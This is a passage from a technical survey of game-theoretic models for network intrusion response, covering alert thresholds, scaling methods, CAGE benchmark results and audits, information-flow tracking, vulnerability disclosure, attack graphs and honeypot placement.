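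Hammar also tested what happens if the defender trains with the wrong attack rate. In the simpler version, the rate stayed at 0.01 in the emulation but changed in the simulator. The simulator then predicted the defender's payoff poorly, but the strategies it produced did almost as well in the emulation as before. This makes sense for a threshold strategy, because a wrong attack rate changes the starting odds but not the weight of each alert, and strong evidence soon outweighs a moderate error in those odds. The test did not change the alert distributions, where an error would affect every update.

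### What the model leaves out

In the model, the defender loses 1 per step during any intrusion, whether the intruder has only scanned the network or has taken over several servers. Hammar and Stadler describe an attacker who wants to compromise as many servers as possible, but the model's state does not include the number compromised. The defender loses at most 2 by closing the gateway, because the game then ends, although a real company would keep losing business until it reopened the gateway. An attacker who quits never comes back, so the defender is never worse off later for having used up its responses on an attacker who soon left.

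In the model, the alert probabilities do not change when the defender responds, even though four of the seven responses drop the traffic that triggers alerts and so should change how many follow. The model also assumes that alert counts in successive steps are independent once the state is known. In practice, a busy customer or a faulty program may cause false alerts for several minutes, and a defender who treats each one as independent evidence will become too confident.

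The most serious limitation is that the attacker chooses only when to start and when to leave. In between, it picks commands at random from the same list of 25, however noisy they are. Hammar and Stadler themselves call the model "simplistic" because it covers the timing of actions but not which action to take. The tests therefore cover an attacker who adapts its timing, but not one who learns to avoid detection.

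With the episode's sensor, alerts from an ordinary intrusion roughly double the defender's odds of an intrusion at each step, as a geometric average. Suppose that a quieter intruder avoids scans and password guessing, and produces low, medium and high counts with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These counts are still higher than normal, but the defender expects a noisy intruder and treats the many low counts as evidence against an intrusion. On average, the alerts now reduce the defender's odds by about 30 per cent at each step. No choice of threshold fully corrects this, because the error is in the belief itself. The defender would need a model in which the attacker also chooses its commands. Hammar and Stadler's later work on decomposition adds such choices for both players, but makes the game much larger.

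## How far do the methods scale to large networks?

The game of responding to alerts treats the whole network as either under attack or not. A game in which the defender chooses which machine to clean needs a state for every combination of clean and compromised machines, so 20 machines require $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ states.

A computer can easily store a belief of a million probabilities, but calculating with it is harder. If any number of machines can change in one step, a single update by Bayes' rule can require adding as many as $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) terms for each attacker action, one for each pair of old and new states. The linear program in heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) has a variable for every pair of a state and an attacker action, so 20 possible attacks produce about 21 million variables at each belief the algorithm visits. Each extra machine doubles the number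 of states. If the defender can clean any set of machines in the same step, the algorithm must also compare a million defensive actions.

### Summarising the belief

A short list of numbers can sometimes replace the full belief. The obvious choice is the probability that each machine is compromised. For 20 machines, this takes 20 numbers instead of about a million, but it does not record which compromises tend to occur together. If two machines are each compromised with probability 0.5, the probability that both are compromised is 0.25 if the compromises are independent, 0.5 if they always coincide, and 0 if they never do.

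Horák and colleagues assume the worst about the missing information by letting the attacker choose, at every step, any belief that fits the list. Suppose two machines run copies of the same service, each is compromised with probability 0.5, and the defender loses 10 only if both are compromised. If the compromises are independent, the expected loss is 2.5, but the compact calculation gives 5 because the attacker can choose the belief that either both machines are compromised or neither is. If the defender instead loses 5 for each compromised machine, the expected loss is 5 under every belief that fits the list, so the compact calculation does not overstate it.

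Since this method only gives the attacker an extra choice, the compact value cannot exceed the game's true value. The defender can therefore still guarantee the compact value as a payoff. Horák and colleagues also prove that the compact value is a convex function of the list, so HSVI can build its lower bound from linear functions as before.

The usual way to construct the upper bound is impractical for large networks. A list of $n$ probabilities is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, and the construction would need a point at each of the cube's $2^n$ corners. In the game that Horák and colleagues study, an extra compromised machine never helps the defender, so an upper bound calculated for one list also holds for any list with higher probabilities. The construction can therefore start with a single point, at the corner where every probability is zero.

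In this game, an intruder tries to reach a target machine. At each step, the intruder picks a route to the target from any machine it already controls, while the defender places a honeypot on one link. If the route avoids the honeypot, the intruder reaches the target and the game ends. Otherwise, the honeypot detects the intruder and raises the cost of crossing that link, and both players can change their plans. The defender's payoff is the intruder's total cost. With $n$ machines there are up to $2^{n-2}+1$ states, because the starting machine is always compromised and the game ends once the target is compromised.

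On a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, the original HSVI ran out of memory on half of the random networks with 11 machines. These games have at most 513 states, far fewer than some of the pursuit and patrol games that HSVI had solved, but the intruder can choose among many routes in each state. The compact version needed less than one gigabyte even for networks of 17 machines, which have up to 32,769 states. On networks of 5 to 10 machines, where the two versions could be compared, the defender's guaranteed payoff was at most 1 per cent lower with the compact version.

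The guarantee still holds for larger networks, but nobody has measured the loss there. The game also suits the method unusually well. It continues only after a detection, so the defender always learns one place where the intruder has been, which may make the missing information less important. The intruder's moves also never fail, and the honeypot never raises a false alarm.

### Splitting the game into parts

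A large game is much easier to solve if it consists of small games that do not affect one another. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition*, apply this idea to a network of 64 nodes, including servers, switches and gateways. A node's state consists of its network zone, which is one of six, whether the attacker has discovered it, and whether the attacker has compromised it. Counting all four combinations of discovery and compromise in each zone gives 24 states per node and $24^{64}$, or about $2 \times 10^{88}$, for the whole network.

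At each step the attacker can act on every node. Guessing passwords compromises a discovered node with probability 0.3, and an exploit does so with probability 0.4. The defender can move a node to another zone, redirect its traffic, shut it down or revoke access to it. Any of these actions always removes the attacker from the node. Both players see the number of alerts at each node, but neither sees the other's part of the state.

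Hammar and Stadler divide the network into *workflows*, groups of nodes that together deliver a service. If no workflow affects another, each can be a separate game. They then divide each workflow into single nodes, which form a tree with the gateway at its root. A working node adds to the value of every node above it, so the game for a single node multiplies the benefit of keeping that node running by the number of nodes that depend on it, including itself. With this adjustment, the best responses for the single nodes combine into a best response for the whole network.

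The last step separates the choice of action from its timing. Since every defensive action removes the attacker, the best action depends only on the node's zone, and the belief matters only for deciding when to act. For each node, the belief covers three possibilities (undiscovered, discovered and compromised), so two numbers describe it. If higher alert counts are always stronger evidence of an attack, a curve, the two-dimensional version of a threshold, separates the beliefs at which the defender should act from those at which it should wait.

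Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, *Decompositional Fictitious Self-Play*, finds best responses for all the nodes in parallel, combines them, averages the result with earlier strategies and repeats the process. For the defender, it uses value iteration to choose the action and a random search to adjust a straight line that approximates the curve. For the attacker, it uses *reinforcement learning*, which improves a strategy by trial and error.

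The estimates of the alert probabilities came from 10,000 half-minute steps on an emulated copy of the network. The strategies' estimated exploitability fell to small values in both simulation and emulation. Neural fictitious self-play, which does not divide the game, made little progress in the same time. A rule that shut down a node after any alert did worse as the attacker learned, while the trained defender improved. The exploitability estimates may be too low because the algorithm computes them with approximate best responses, which can miss a weakness.

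The division is exact only if the nodes are independent. In the model, compromising one machine does not make it easier to compromise another, which excludes attackers who steal a password on one server and use it on the next. Suppose the defender loses 2 if server A is left compromised and 3 by cleaning it, and the attacker is about to attack server B, whose compromise would lose the defender 10. A defender who considers A alone will not clean it. But if passwords on A raise the chance of a successful attack on B from 0.4 to 0.9, the expected loss from leaving the intruder on A is $2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$, so the defender should clean it.

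The test network also breaks the assumption that workflows share nothing except the gateway. The ten listed workflows have 96 members in total, although the network has only 64 nodes, because several workflows share switches and two share a server. The divided game is therefore an approximation for this network. The separation of action from timing would also no longer hold if clean-ups could fail, because the defender might then prefer a stronger action when a compromise was more likely.

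### Building up a set of strategies

A third approach keeps the whole network but considers only a few strategies at a time. In the *double oracle* algorithm, each player starts with a small set of strategies. The algorithm calculates the payoff for every pair, solves the resulting matrix game, and searches all possible strategies for each player's best response to the opponent's mixed strategy. It adds these best responses to the sets and repeats until neither player can gain by using a strategy outside their set.

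For example, suppose five servers are worth 10, 8, 3, 2 and 1. The defender guards one server and the attacker attacks one. If the attacked server is unguarded, the defender loses its value. Both players start with only the first server as an option. The attacker does better by attacking the second, so the attacker adds that option and the defender adds the option of guarding it. With these two options each, the defender guards the first server with probability 5/9 and loses 4.44 on average. Attacking any other server would gain the attacker at most 3, so the algorithm stops with a two-by-two table, which would be no larger if the network had a thousand more servers worth 3 or less.

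If the best responses are exact, the algorithm ends at an equilibrium of the full game. In a large network, finding even one best response is hard, so researchers train a neural network to play against the opponent's current mix of strategies. They also estimate the payoffs in the table by simulation. If every estimate is within $\tau$ of the true payoff, a player at the table's equilibrium could still gain up to $2\tau$ by switching to another strategy in the table, because the equilibrium payoff may be overestimated and the other strategy's payoff underestimated. Halving the random error takes about four times as many simulations. The table also grows quickly. When each player has 20 strategies, adding one more to each set creates 41 new pairs to simulate.

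*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, presented by Michael Lanier and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik in February 2026, introduces a method called MetaDOAR. It speeds up the search for best responses by scoring every device and considering actions only on the few that score highest. With the experiments' settings, that is one device in a network of 10 and four in a network of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores its estimates of how good each action is and reuses them when the network looks similar.

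The experiments simulate a scenario based on the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign. The table compares MetaDOAR with the best of six other methods at each network size, by average player payoff per device.

| Devices | MetaDOAR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.52 | 50.01 |
| 50 | 2.97 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

MetaDOAR scored highest at every size, but each figure comes from only two training runs, and its lead at 10 devices is far smaller than the variation between runs. It is also unclear whether a higher score means better defence. The score is the average of the attacker's and defender's payoffs, which is always zero in a zero-sum game, so the positive scores cannot come from the zero-sum game that the paper defines. *CyGym*, which introduced the simulator, describes its game as non-zero-sum. In such a game, a high score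 may mean that the attacker did well, and it does not measure how much either player could gain by switching strategy.

The paper proves that if the step that discards devices never removes an action whose value exceeds that of the best remaining action by more than $\Delta$, the resulting strategy is within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of a best response, or $100\Delta$ at the paper's discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. The proof assumes that the player can work out the true state from its observations and knows the exact value of every action. It does not cover errors in training or in the stored estimates, and the paper does not measure $\Delta$. The experiments therefore show that the calculation can run on 10,000 devices, but not how close its strategies are to an equilibrium.

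Language models could also replace a computationally intensive solver. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used a conventional solver to find honeypot placements for 270 games on networks of 8 to 25 nodes, and trained six language models to predict the new equilibrium after a node leaves. Training made all six less exploitable, and the best of them beat every untrained model. No untrained model, including four commercial ones, did as well as spreading the honeypots evenly. The conventional solver has to supply the training answers, and these networks are small enough for it, so the results do not yet show that language models can solve larger games. The models also predict a one-step equilibrium on a known network, so the results do not cover hidden intrusions.

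### When the attacker follows a script

Much research on automated defence uses the CAGE challenges, a series of simulated company networks, to train and test defenders. The second, CAGE-2, has 13 machines. The defender chooses among 145 actions, according to *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026). An exploit fails if it targets a decoy service, and the intrusion detection system may miss a real exploit. In these respects CAGE-2 resembles a partially observable stochastic game, but its attacker follows a fixed script.

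If $\pi_A(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the script chooses action $b$ in state $s$, the transition probabilities that the defender faces are

$$P_A(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_A(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The attacker's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The script is now another source of chance, and the game reduces to a POMDP with the defender as its only player. If the script's actions depend on earlier events, the modeller can add a record of those events to the state.

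A high score then means the defender has found a good response to this particular script. In a zero-sum game, the score is only an upper limit on the payoff the defender can guarantee, because another attacker might do more damage.

*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) formalises the one-player problem with a model that covers 11 of the machines. The model has about $10^{39}$ states, because it records the attacker's access to each machine, the services running there and the services that the attacker has found. A belief over so many states is too large to store, so the method, BF-PPO, represents it by a collection of sample states, called particles. To update the belief, BF-PPO picks a particle at random, simulates the defender's latest action from that state, and keeps the resulting state if the simulation produces the signal that the defender actually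 saw. It repeats this until it has enough particles, then draws one and gives it to a neural network, which chooses the next action.

This method avoids the huge belief but loses some of its information, because the neural network receives one possible state with no indication of whether that state is nearly certain or one of many. The simulator that updates the particles also contains the attacker's script, so the defender effectively knows how the attacker behaves.

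The two main attacker scripts in CAGE-2 are B-line, which heads straight for the most important server, and Meander, which tries to take over each machine it finds. Scores are negative because they add up the defender's losses. The defender loses 10 points for each step in which the attacker disrupts the main server, and 1 point for restoring a machine. Over 100 steps, BF-PPO scored −12.82 against B-line and −11.56 against Meander. CARDIFF, the top entry in the challenge, scored −13.76 and −16.6. Over 30 steps against B-line, both methods scored about −3.4.

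BF-PPO trained separately for each attacker. CARDIFF also trained a specialist for each, and then had to choose which one to use, as *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains. In that paper's experiments, defenders trained against one scripted attacker were tested against both. Even against Meander, a defender trained only against Meander did slightly worse than one trained against both attackers, so training against a wider range of attackers may help. The game between two adapting players is left to future work in the CAGE-2 model's paper.

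The usual score can also miss intrusions. Bates and colleagues point out that if an attacker compromises a machine and the defender cleans it later in the same step, neither the reward nor the next observation records the compromise. They propose counting the compromised machines during the step as well as at its end, and using the larger number. Even a brief compromise may give an attacker time to copy a password.

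### The audit of CAGE 4

In CAGE 4, a team of defending agents protects a larger company network. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) audits KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. The audit matters because almost all the evidence for learned defence comes from simulators and small test networks. Rice and colleagues know of no live network whose defender learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

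The standard attacker in CAGE 4 chooses its actions with fixed probabilities that depend on how much access it has to a machine. Rice and colleagues wrote a variant called Wrecker, which has the same actions but uses them more aggressively. For example, after scanning a machine in a subnet it has not fully explored, Wrecker tries an exploit with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. It also returns more often to machines it already controls and spends more time disrupting services.

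| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Score reproduced in the audit | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| Paired test, standard attacker | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Paired test, Wrecker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

The audit closely reproduced both published scores, but both defenders lost about six times as much against Wrecker. Rice and colleagues designed Wrecker by hand, without searching for the defenders' weaknesses, so an attacker optimised against either defender could do at least this much damage. The test does not show how well the defenders would do after training against Wrecker. H-MARL Expert still did better than KEEP, so the standard score ranked the two correctly in this case.

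Small differences between scores mean little. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's random choices, which account for 88.9 per cent of the variation in KEEP's results between episodes. Two runs of the same defender, each averaged over 100 episodes, differed by up to 14.9 points, while 4.65 points separated the top two entries in the challenge. Retraining adds more variation, as three new versions of KEEP trained with repaired code scored between −316.72 and −189.97.

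The defending team also loses one point each time it orders an agent to restore a machine, a penalty that the published reward tables leave out. This penalty accounts for 41.4 per cent of KEEP's loss and 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders in the paired test. Most of H-MARL Expert's lead therefore comes from ordering fewer restorations.

Restoring a machine takes five steps. If an agent receives another order in the meantime, the simulator silently discards it but still applies the penalty for a restoration. The observations described in the challenge's documentation do not include whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem by reading this information from elsewhere in the simulator. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 145.98 points, although the simulator carried out exactly the same actions. They also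 examined five published tables that compare defenders on CAGE 4, and none gave all the details needed to make its scores comparable, such as which attacker the defenders faced.

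## What other security problems have been modelled this way?

Researchers have also used stochastic games to decide which machines to protect, where to inspect data, when to reveal a software flaw, which countermeasures to apply and where to place decoys. Each time, the modeller must decide how much of the state the defender can see. This choice largely determines how hard the game is to solve and often changes what the defender should do.

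### Machines that depend on one another

*Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) models a network in which breaching one machine weakens others. At each step, the attacker attacks one machine or none, and the defender protects one or none. Both players know which machines the attacker already holds, so only the opponent's current move is hidden. Any attack can fail, even on an unprotected machine.

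Two sets of numbers describe how the machines depend on each other. The first spreads each machine's worth over the machines it relies on. In a three-machine example, the machines are worth 10, 10 and 20 on their own. A fifth of machine 2's worth depends on machine 1 and a tenth on machine 3, while a tenth of machine 1's worth depends on machine 3. An attacker who takes machine 1 therefore gains $0.9 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10 = 11$. Taking machine 2 gains 7, and taking machine 3 gains 22.

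The second set measures each machine's support $h$ against attacks, between 0 and 1. Some of it comes from the machine itself and the rest from its neighbours. An attack succeeds with probability $0.7 - 0.3h$ on an unprotected machine and $0.5 - 0.3h$ on a protected one. Machine 2 starts with a support of 0.8, of which machine 3 supplies 0.3. When machine 3 is compromised, the chance of breaking into an unprotected machine 2 rises from 0.46 to 0.55.

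After a failed attack, the game ends with probability 0.3, which keeps the total payoff finite, as in Shapley's original model. If the attacker already holds some machines, the defender may instead restore them all, with probability 0.2. The game is zero-sum and has $2^3 = 8$ states. Value iteration found the values to within 0.0001 in 56 rounds. While all three machines are healthy, the players choose as follows:

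| | Gain from taking it | Attacker attacks it | Defender protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Machine 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine 3 | 22 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

The attacker usually targets machine 1 because the defender almost always protects machine 3, which is worth twice as much. The defender's expected loss is 19.6.

Nguyen and colleagues specify that when a machine falls, the others lose the part of their worth that depended on it, but the printed values match a calculation in which the others keep their full original worth. Under the stated rule, the defender's loss is 18.8, and the opening strategies hardly change, but later play changes more. After machine 1 falls, the attacker should always attack machine 3 and the defender should always protect it, whereas in the printed solution the attacker chooses machine 2 with probability 0.66.

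A breach makes the remaining machines easier to attack, but this adds surprisingly little to the defender's loss in this example. Without this effect, the loss under the stated rule would be 18.4, about 2 per cent lower. Machines that share passwords would probably depend on one another much more strongly than these three do.

### Tracking suspicious data

An intruder who stays in a computer for weeks has to read files, start programs and open connections. *Dynamic information flow tracking* marks data from suspicious sources, such as a network connection, and follows it between programs and files. The defender can stop a marked flow and inspect it closely, but inspections use memory and slow the computer.

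A group centred on the University of Washington has modelled a defender's choice of where to inspect. In *Stochastic Dynamic Information Flow Tracking game using supervised learning* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2024), the state is the marked flow's current location, which both players know. The attacker chooses the next program or file, and the defender simultaneously chooses one of the possible next locations to inspect, or none. An inspection in the right place may miss the attack, and one in the wrong place may raise a false alarm, after which the defender believes the intruder has been caught and stops looking. The attacker wins if it reaches a target or a false alarm occurs, and the defender wins if it catches the attacker or the attacker gives up.

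Suppose the attacker can go through either of two programs at each move. An inspection catches the attacker with probability 0.8 in the right place and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1 in the wrong one. The defender's best strategy is to inspect each program half the time. If $V_n$ is the defender's chance of winning when the attacker is $n$ moves from the target, then

$$V_n = \tfrac12\big(0.8 + 0.2\,V_{n-1}\big) + \tfrac12\big(0.9\,V_{n-1}\big) = 0.4 + 0.55\,V_{n-1}, \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

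The defender wins with probability 0.40 when one move remains, 0.62 with two and 0.74 with three. If the false alarm rate were 0.5, these probabilities would be 0.40, 0.54 and 0.59. False alarms do the most harm early in an attack, when they deprive the defender of several later chances to catch the intruder.

This game has no discounting, so the contraction argument behind Shapley's method does not apply. Moothedath and colleagues instead start value iteration from zero and show that the values never fall from one round to the next and never exceed the reward for winning, so they converge. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and a small change between two rounds does not guarantee that the values are close to their limit. If data can never return to an earlier location, one backward pass from the targets gives the exact values.

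Moothedath and colleagues built two games from the logs of staged attacks on a Linux computer. One attack imitated a government hacking team that broke into a web browser. They turned its log into a graph of 299 nodes, which were programs, files and connections. They reduced these to 30 by merging files in the same folder and removing everything not on a path to the target. Value iteration took 32 rounds. The other attack used ransomware, and they reduced its graph from 173 nodes to 18.

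The researchers used the ransomware graph to study the case where neither side knows the false alarm and miss rates. Their method generates random pairs of strategies, records how often each side wins from each location, and trains a neural network to predict these results. It then works backwards through the graph, using the predictions in place of the unknown values. With a reward of 10 for winning, the average error was 0.007. A greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest possible payoff and ignores the opponent's likely reply, had an average error of 1.36 and was wrong at 8 of the 18 locations where the value was not already known.

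The algorithm isn't given the rates, but they still determine the results it learns from. A real defender would have to stage a great many attacks to get those results, and one of the tests used 100,000 training samples. Measuring the rates directly could take much less effort. If the true miss rate at a location is 0.2, inspecting 100 known attacks there gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.04. The neural network is therefore most useful when a defender can observe who wins but cannot tell which inspections failed.

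*Learning Equilibria in Stochastic Information Flow Tracking Games with Partial Knowledge* (Misra, Moothedath and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier version of the game with a penalty for analysing harmless data, which makes it general-sum. Inspections can miss an attack, but no false alarm can end the game. In the experiments, the attacker gains 500 by reaching the target, loses 500 if caught and loses 400 by giving up. The attacker should therefore continue unless the chance of being caught exceeds 90 per cent.

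Misra and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict the players' payoffs and then improved each player's strategy in turn. To check the result, they made 100 random changes to each player's strategy. On a random graph with 50 locations, two of the changes helped the attacker and none helped the defender. On a 12-location graph from a real attack program that captures screenshots, no change helped either player. These tests are weaker evidence than a low exploitability would be, because a random change to many probabilities is unlikely to find the weakness that a best response would exploit.

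### Intruders who know the detection strategy

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, published in March 2026, considers intruders who know the detection strategy and plan their route accordingly. In the tracking game, by contrast, the attacker does not know where the next inspection will be.

The two assumptions are more alike than they look, because an attacker who knows the defender's probabilities still does not know which location the defender will pick this time. In the two-program example, an attacker who learns that the defender inspects each program half the time still has a 40 per cent chance of being caught on the next move. The knowledge helps if the defender departs from the equilibrium. If the defender inspects one program 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, an attacker who chooses at random is still caught 40 per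 cent of the time, but one who knows the probabilities attacks the program inspected less often and is caught only 24 per cent of the time.

In a general-sum game such as Misra and colleagues', whether the attacker knows the defender's strategy can matter even if the defender makes no mistake, because a known strategy can deter an attack, as in the earlier example of a server with an automatic rebuilding script. Some intruders in the 2026 work know the defence only roughly, whereas the attacker in Moothedath and colleagues' game always knows which flows the defender has marked.

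### Using, patching or disclosing a flaw

A government that discovers a flaw in widely used software can attack others with it, keep it for later, or disclose it so that everyone can install a patch. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models this decision as a zero-sum game between two players who both use the software. Neither knows whether the other has found the flaw.

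Attacking and patching can each help the rival. The victim of an attack may detect it, copy the exploit and turn it against the attacker, which Bao and colleagues call ricocheting. A patch reveals where the flaw was, so the rival can build an exploit and use it on machines that have not yet been patched. Chance determines when each player finds the flaw and whether a victim manages to copy an exploit.

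Two-sided uncertainty of this kind normally leads to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Bao and colleagues avoid the chain by assuming that everyone knows how skilled both players are. If player 2 finds the flaw with probability $p$ in each round, player 1's belief $b$ that player 2 has it becomes

$$b' = 1 - (1-b)(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.5$, the belief rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three rounds. Player 2 can do the same calculation, so it knows what player 1 believes. The two beliefs become part of a state that both players can see, and the game can be solved backwards from a chosen last round. Once a player discloses the flaw, the solution is simpler because only the discloser still has a choice to make. The other player should attack as soon as it has an exploit, since an attack can no longer reveal anything.

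In one example, player 1 gains 1 from each round of attacks and player 2 gains 20, perhaps because player 1 has more machines to lose. Player 2 has a 0.9 probability of copying an exploit from an attack and player 1 has only a 0.2 probability, but player 1 patches much faster. Player 1's best plan is to disclose the flaw, protect its own machines and start attacking two rounds later, while many of player 2's machines are still vulnerable. Earlier models could not produce this plan because they allowed each player only a single choice between attacking and disclosing.

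In another example, both players disclose the flaw rather than attack. Player 1 would gain only 2 by attacking, but the attack would, with probability 0.9, give player 2 an exploit worth 20 in every later round. If exploits could not be copied, both players would attack as soon as they found the flaw. Player 1 would also attack if player 2 were slower to install patches. In an earlier model, at least one side should always attack. These examples show that this result depends on leaving out what an attack reveals.

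Bao and colleagues tested their approach on records from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The team Shellphish had come third with 254,452 points by attacking and patching as soon as it could. With the model's choices, it would have scored 268,543, enough for second place and an extra $250,000 in prize money. In a separate test on the contest's last rounds, the model improved the score on 5 of 11 programs, and it withdrew some patches once it became clear how much they reduced a program's availability.

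The calculation kept every other team's behaviour fixed and, because the contest was not zero-sum, optimised one round at a time. The higher score therefore shows that Shellphish could have responded better to those opponents, but the calculation did not test the long-term plans that are the model's main contribution.

The solution method is weak because it considers only fixed actions. It chooses the one with the best worst case, as if the rival could see the choice before replying. As in Chang and White's model, a player therefore gains nothing by acting unpredictably. The method finds an equilibrium only in games that have one in which no player randomises.

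Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that a player in their model learns nothing from a round in which it detects no attack. Suppose player 1 thinks there is an even chance that player 2 has an exploit, and expects player 2 to attack as soon as it has one. If player 1 detects 90 per cent of attacks, a round without a detected attack should reduce its belief from 0.5 to $0.05/0.55 \approx 0.09$. In the model, the belief never falls. A player may therefore disclose a flaw too early because it fears a rival who has probably not found it. This would be hard to correct, because what a player should infer from detecting no attack depends on the rival's strategy, which the shortcut was designed to leave out of the belief.

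### Deriving defences from attack graphs

An *attack graph* shows how an intruder could combine the flaws in a network. Each step has preconditions, such as access to a service with a known flaw, and gives the intruder a new capability if it succeeds. Software can generate these graphs from a description of the network. Khakpour and Parker turn such a graph into a game in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) and develop the method further in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Attack-Defence Analysis in Software Systems* (2024).

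The state records the attacker's capabilities and which flaws remain. The players take turns, with the attacker trying to gain capabilities and the defender trying to block or remove them. Actions on both sides can fail. In one example, the attacker wants to crash a server and can reach its remote login service either directly or through a second server. An attempt to crash the server works with probability 0.74. Patching the flaw on the second server works with probability 0.85 and also removes any control the attacker has gained there.

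If the defender sees every step, PRISM-games, a program for analysing stochastic games, can directly find a strategy that meets a stated objective, such as keeping the probability of a compromise below 0.1 whatever the attacker does. But the defender may not see some of the attacker's steps, perhaps because monitoring them would be too expensive. The game is then one-sided, because the attacker still sees everything.

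Khakpour and Parker remove the hidden steps before solving the game. Suppose the defender cannot detect the exploit that gives the attacker control of the second server. The defender can still see whether the conditions for the exploit hold and whether the attacker then connects to the first server. The new game lets an attacker who meets those conditions make that connection directly. It has no hidden state, and having fewer states makes it much faster to solve.

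They prove that the resulting defence is valid in the original game, provided that everything that triggers a defensive action is visible and the objective has no deadline. The method therefore suits a defender who reacts to definite events, but not one who becomes more suspicious after several ambiguous alerts, because it treats a hidden step only as possible or impossible, not as more or less likely. The model also assumes that the defender notices every visible step immediately.

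An attacker's chance of success can depend heavily on whether the defender sees a step in time. Suppose the two sides take turns. The attacker needs one more step, which succeeds with probability 0.74 at each try, and the defender can block it permanently with probability 0.85 at each try. If the defender misses the preceding step, the attacker moves first and eventually succeeds with probability $0.74/(1 - 0.26 \times 0.15) = 0.77$. If the defender sees that step and moves first, the attacker's probability of success falls to $0.15 \times 0.77 \approx 0.12$. Hiding the preceding step therefore makes a successful attack more than six times as likely, even though the success rate of each action is unchanged.

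### Placing honeypots

In the honeypot game that Horák and colleagues solved by summarising the defender's belief, the intruder does not know which link the honeypot is currently on. A small example shows how much this secrecy can help the defender.

Suppose an intruder can reach the target by two routes, which take 4 and 6 units of time and effort, and a honeypot adds 6 units to the route it is on. If the intruder can see the honeypot, the defender does best to put it on the easier route, and the intruder uses the other one, which takes 6 units. If the honeypot's position is hidden, the defender can put it on the easier route two-thirds of the time and on the other route one-third of the time, so that both routes take 8 units on average. Without a honeypot, the intruder would need only 4 units, so half of the honeypot's benefit comes from keeping its position secret.

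### What the defender can see

| Problem | What the defender cannot see | What may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent machines | The attacker's current move | Attacks |
| Tracking data | The attacker's next location | Inspections |
| Software flaws | Whether the rival has the flaw | Finding the flaw, copying an exploit |
| Attack graphs | Some of the attacker's steps | Attacks and countermeasures |
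| Honeypots | Which machines the intruder controls | Nothing |

All five games have two players and a limited set of states or capabilities, and the players normally know how likely each action is to succeed. Failed actions are easy to handle mathematically in all five. Hidden states are harder, and most of the models are built to avoid the full belief calculation. Nguyen and colleagues let the defender see every breach, and Moothedath and colleagues let the defender see the flow's location. Bao and colleagues calculate beliefs mainly from skills that are known to both players, and Khakpour and Parker remove the hidden steps. The honeypot game is the only one in which the defender has to work out where the intruder is from a strategy that the intruder is choosing at the same time, and no action fails in that game.

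These simplifications can make a defence look stronger than it is. In the three-machine network, a defender who knows that machine 3 has been breached protects machine 1 with probability 0.66, so an attack on machine 1 succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A defender who missed the breach would keep protecting machine 3 with probability 0.93, and an attack on machine 1 would then succeed 42 per cent of the time.

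The tracking game has a similar gap. Moothedath and colleagues point out that the defender cannot tell malicious data from harmless data, but every play of their game follows an attack. Suppose that one marked flow in a thousand is malicious, and that inspections flag 80 per cent of malicious flows and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would then be real. The defender in the game abandons the search after the first alarm, and under these conditions would almost always do so because of harmless data. The defender would need a belief about whether an attack was under way, which would turn the tracking problem into a partially observable game.

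## Where do the model's probabilities come from, and what if they are wrong?

To solve any of these games, a defender needs to know how likely each action is to succeed, how likely each alert is in each state, and how much loss each outcome causes. Researchers take these numbers from expert judgement, vulnerability scores, records of past incidents, or measurements on an emulated copy of the network.

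### Four sources of numbers

Experts can estimate any number the model needs, including losses that nobody can measure. Lye and Wing set their success rates by intuition. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, similarly choose a probability of 0.2 that a healthy server becomes compromised in one step, and add another 0.2 for each compromised neighbour. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, used an outside party's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for each machine in a test network of 37 virtual machines. Such ratings may put the machines in the right order, but a game also adds them up, so switching off a machine rated 5 for one step counts as much as switching off a machine rated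 1 for five steps, which the raters may not have meant.

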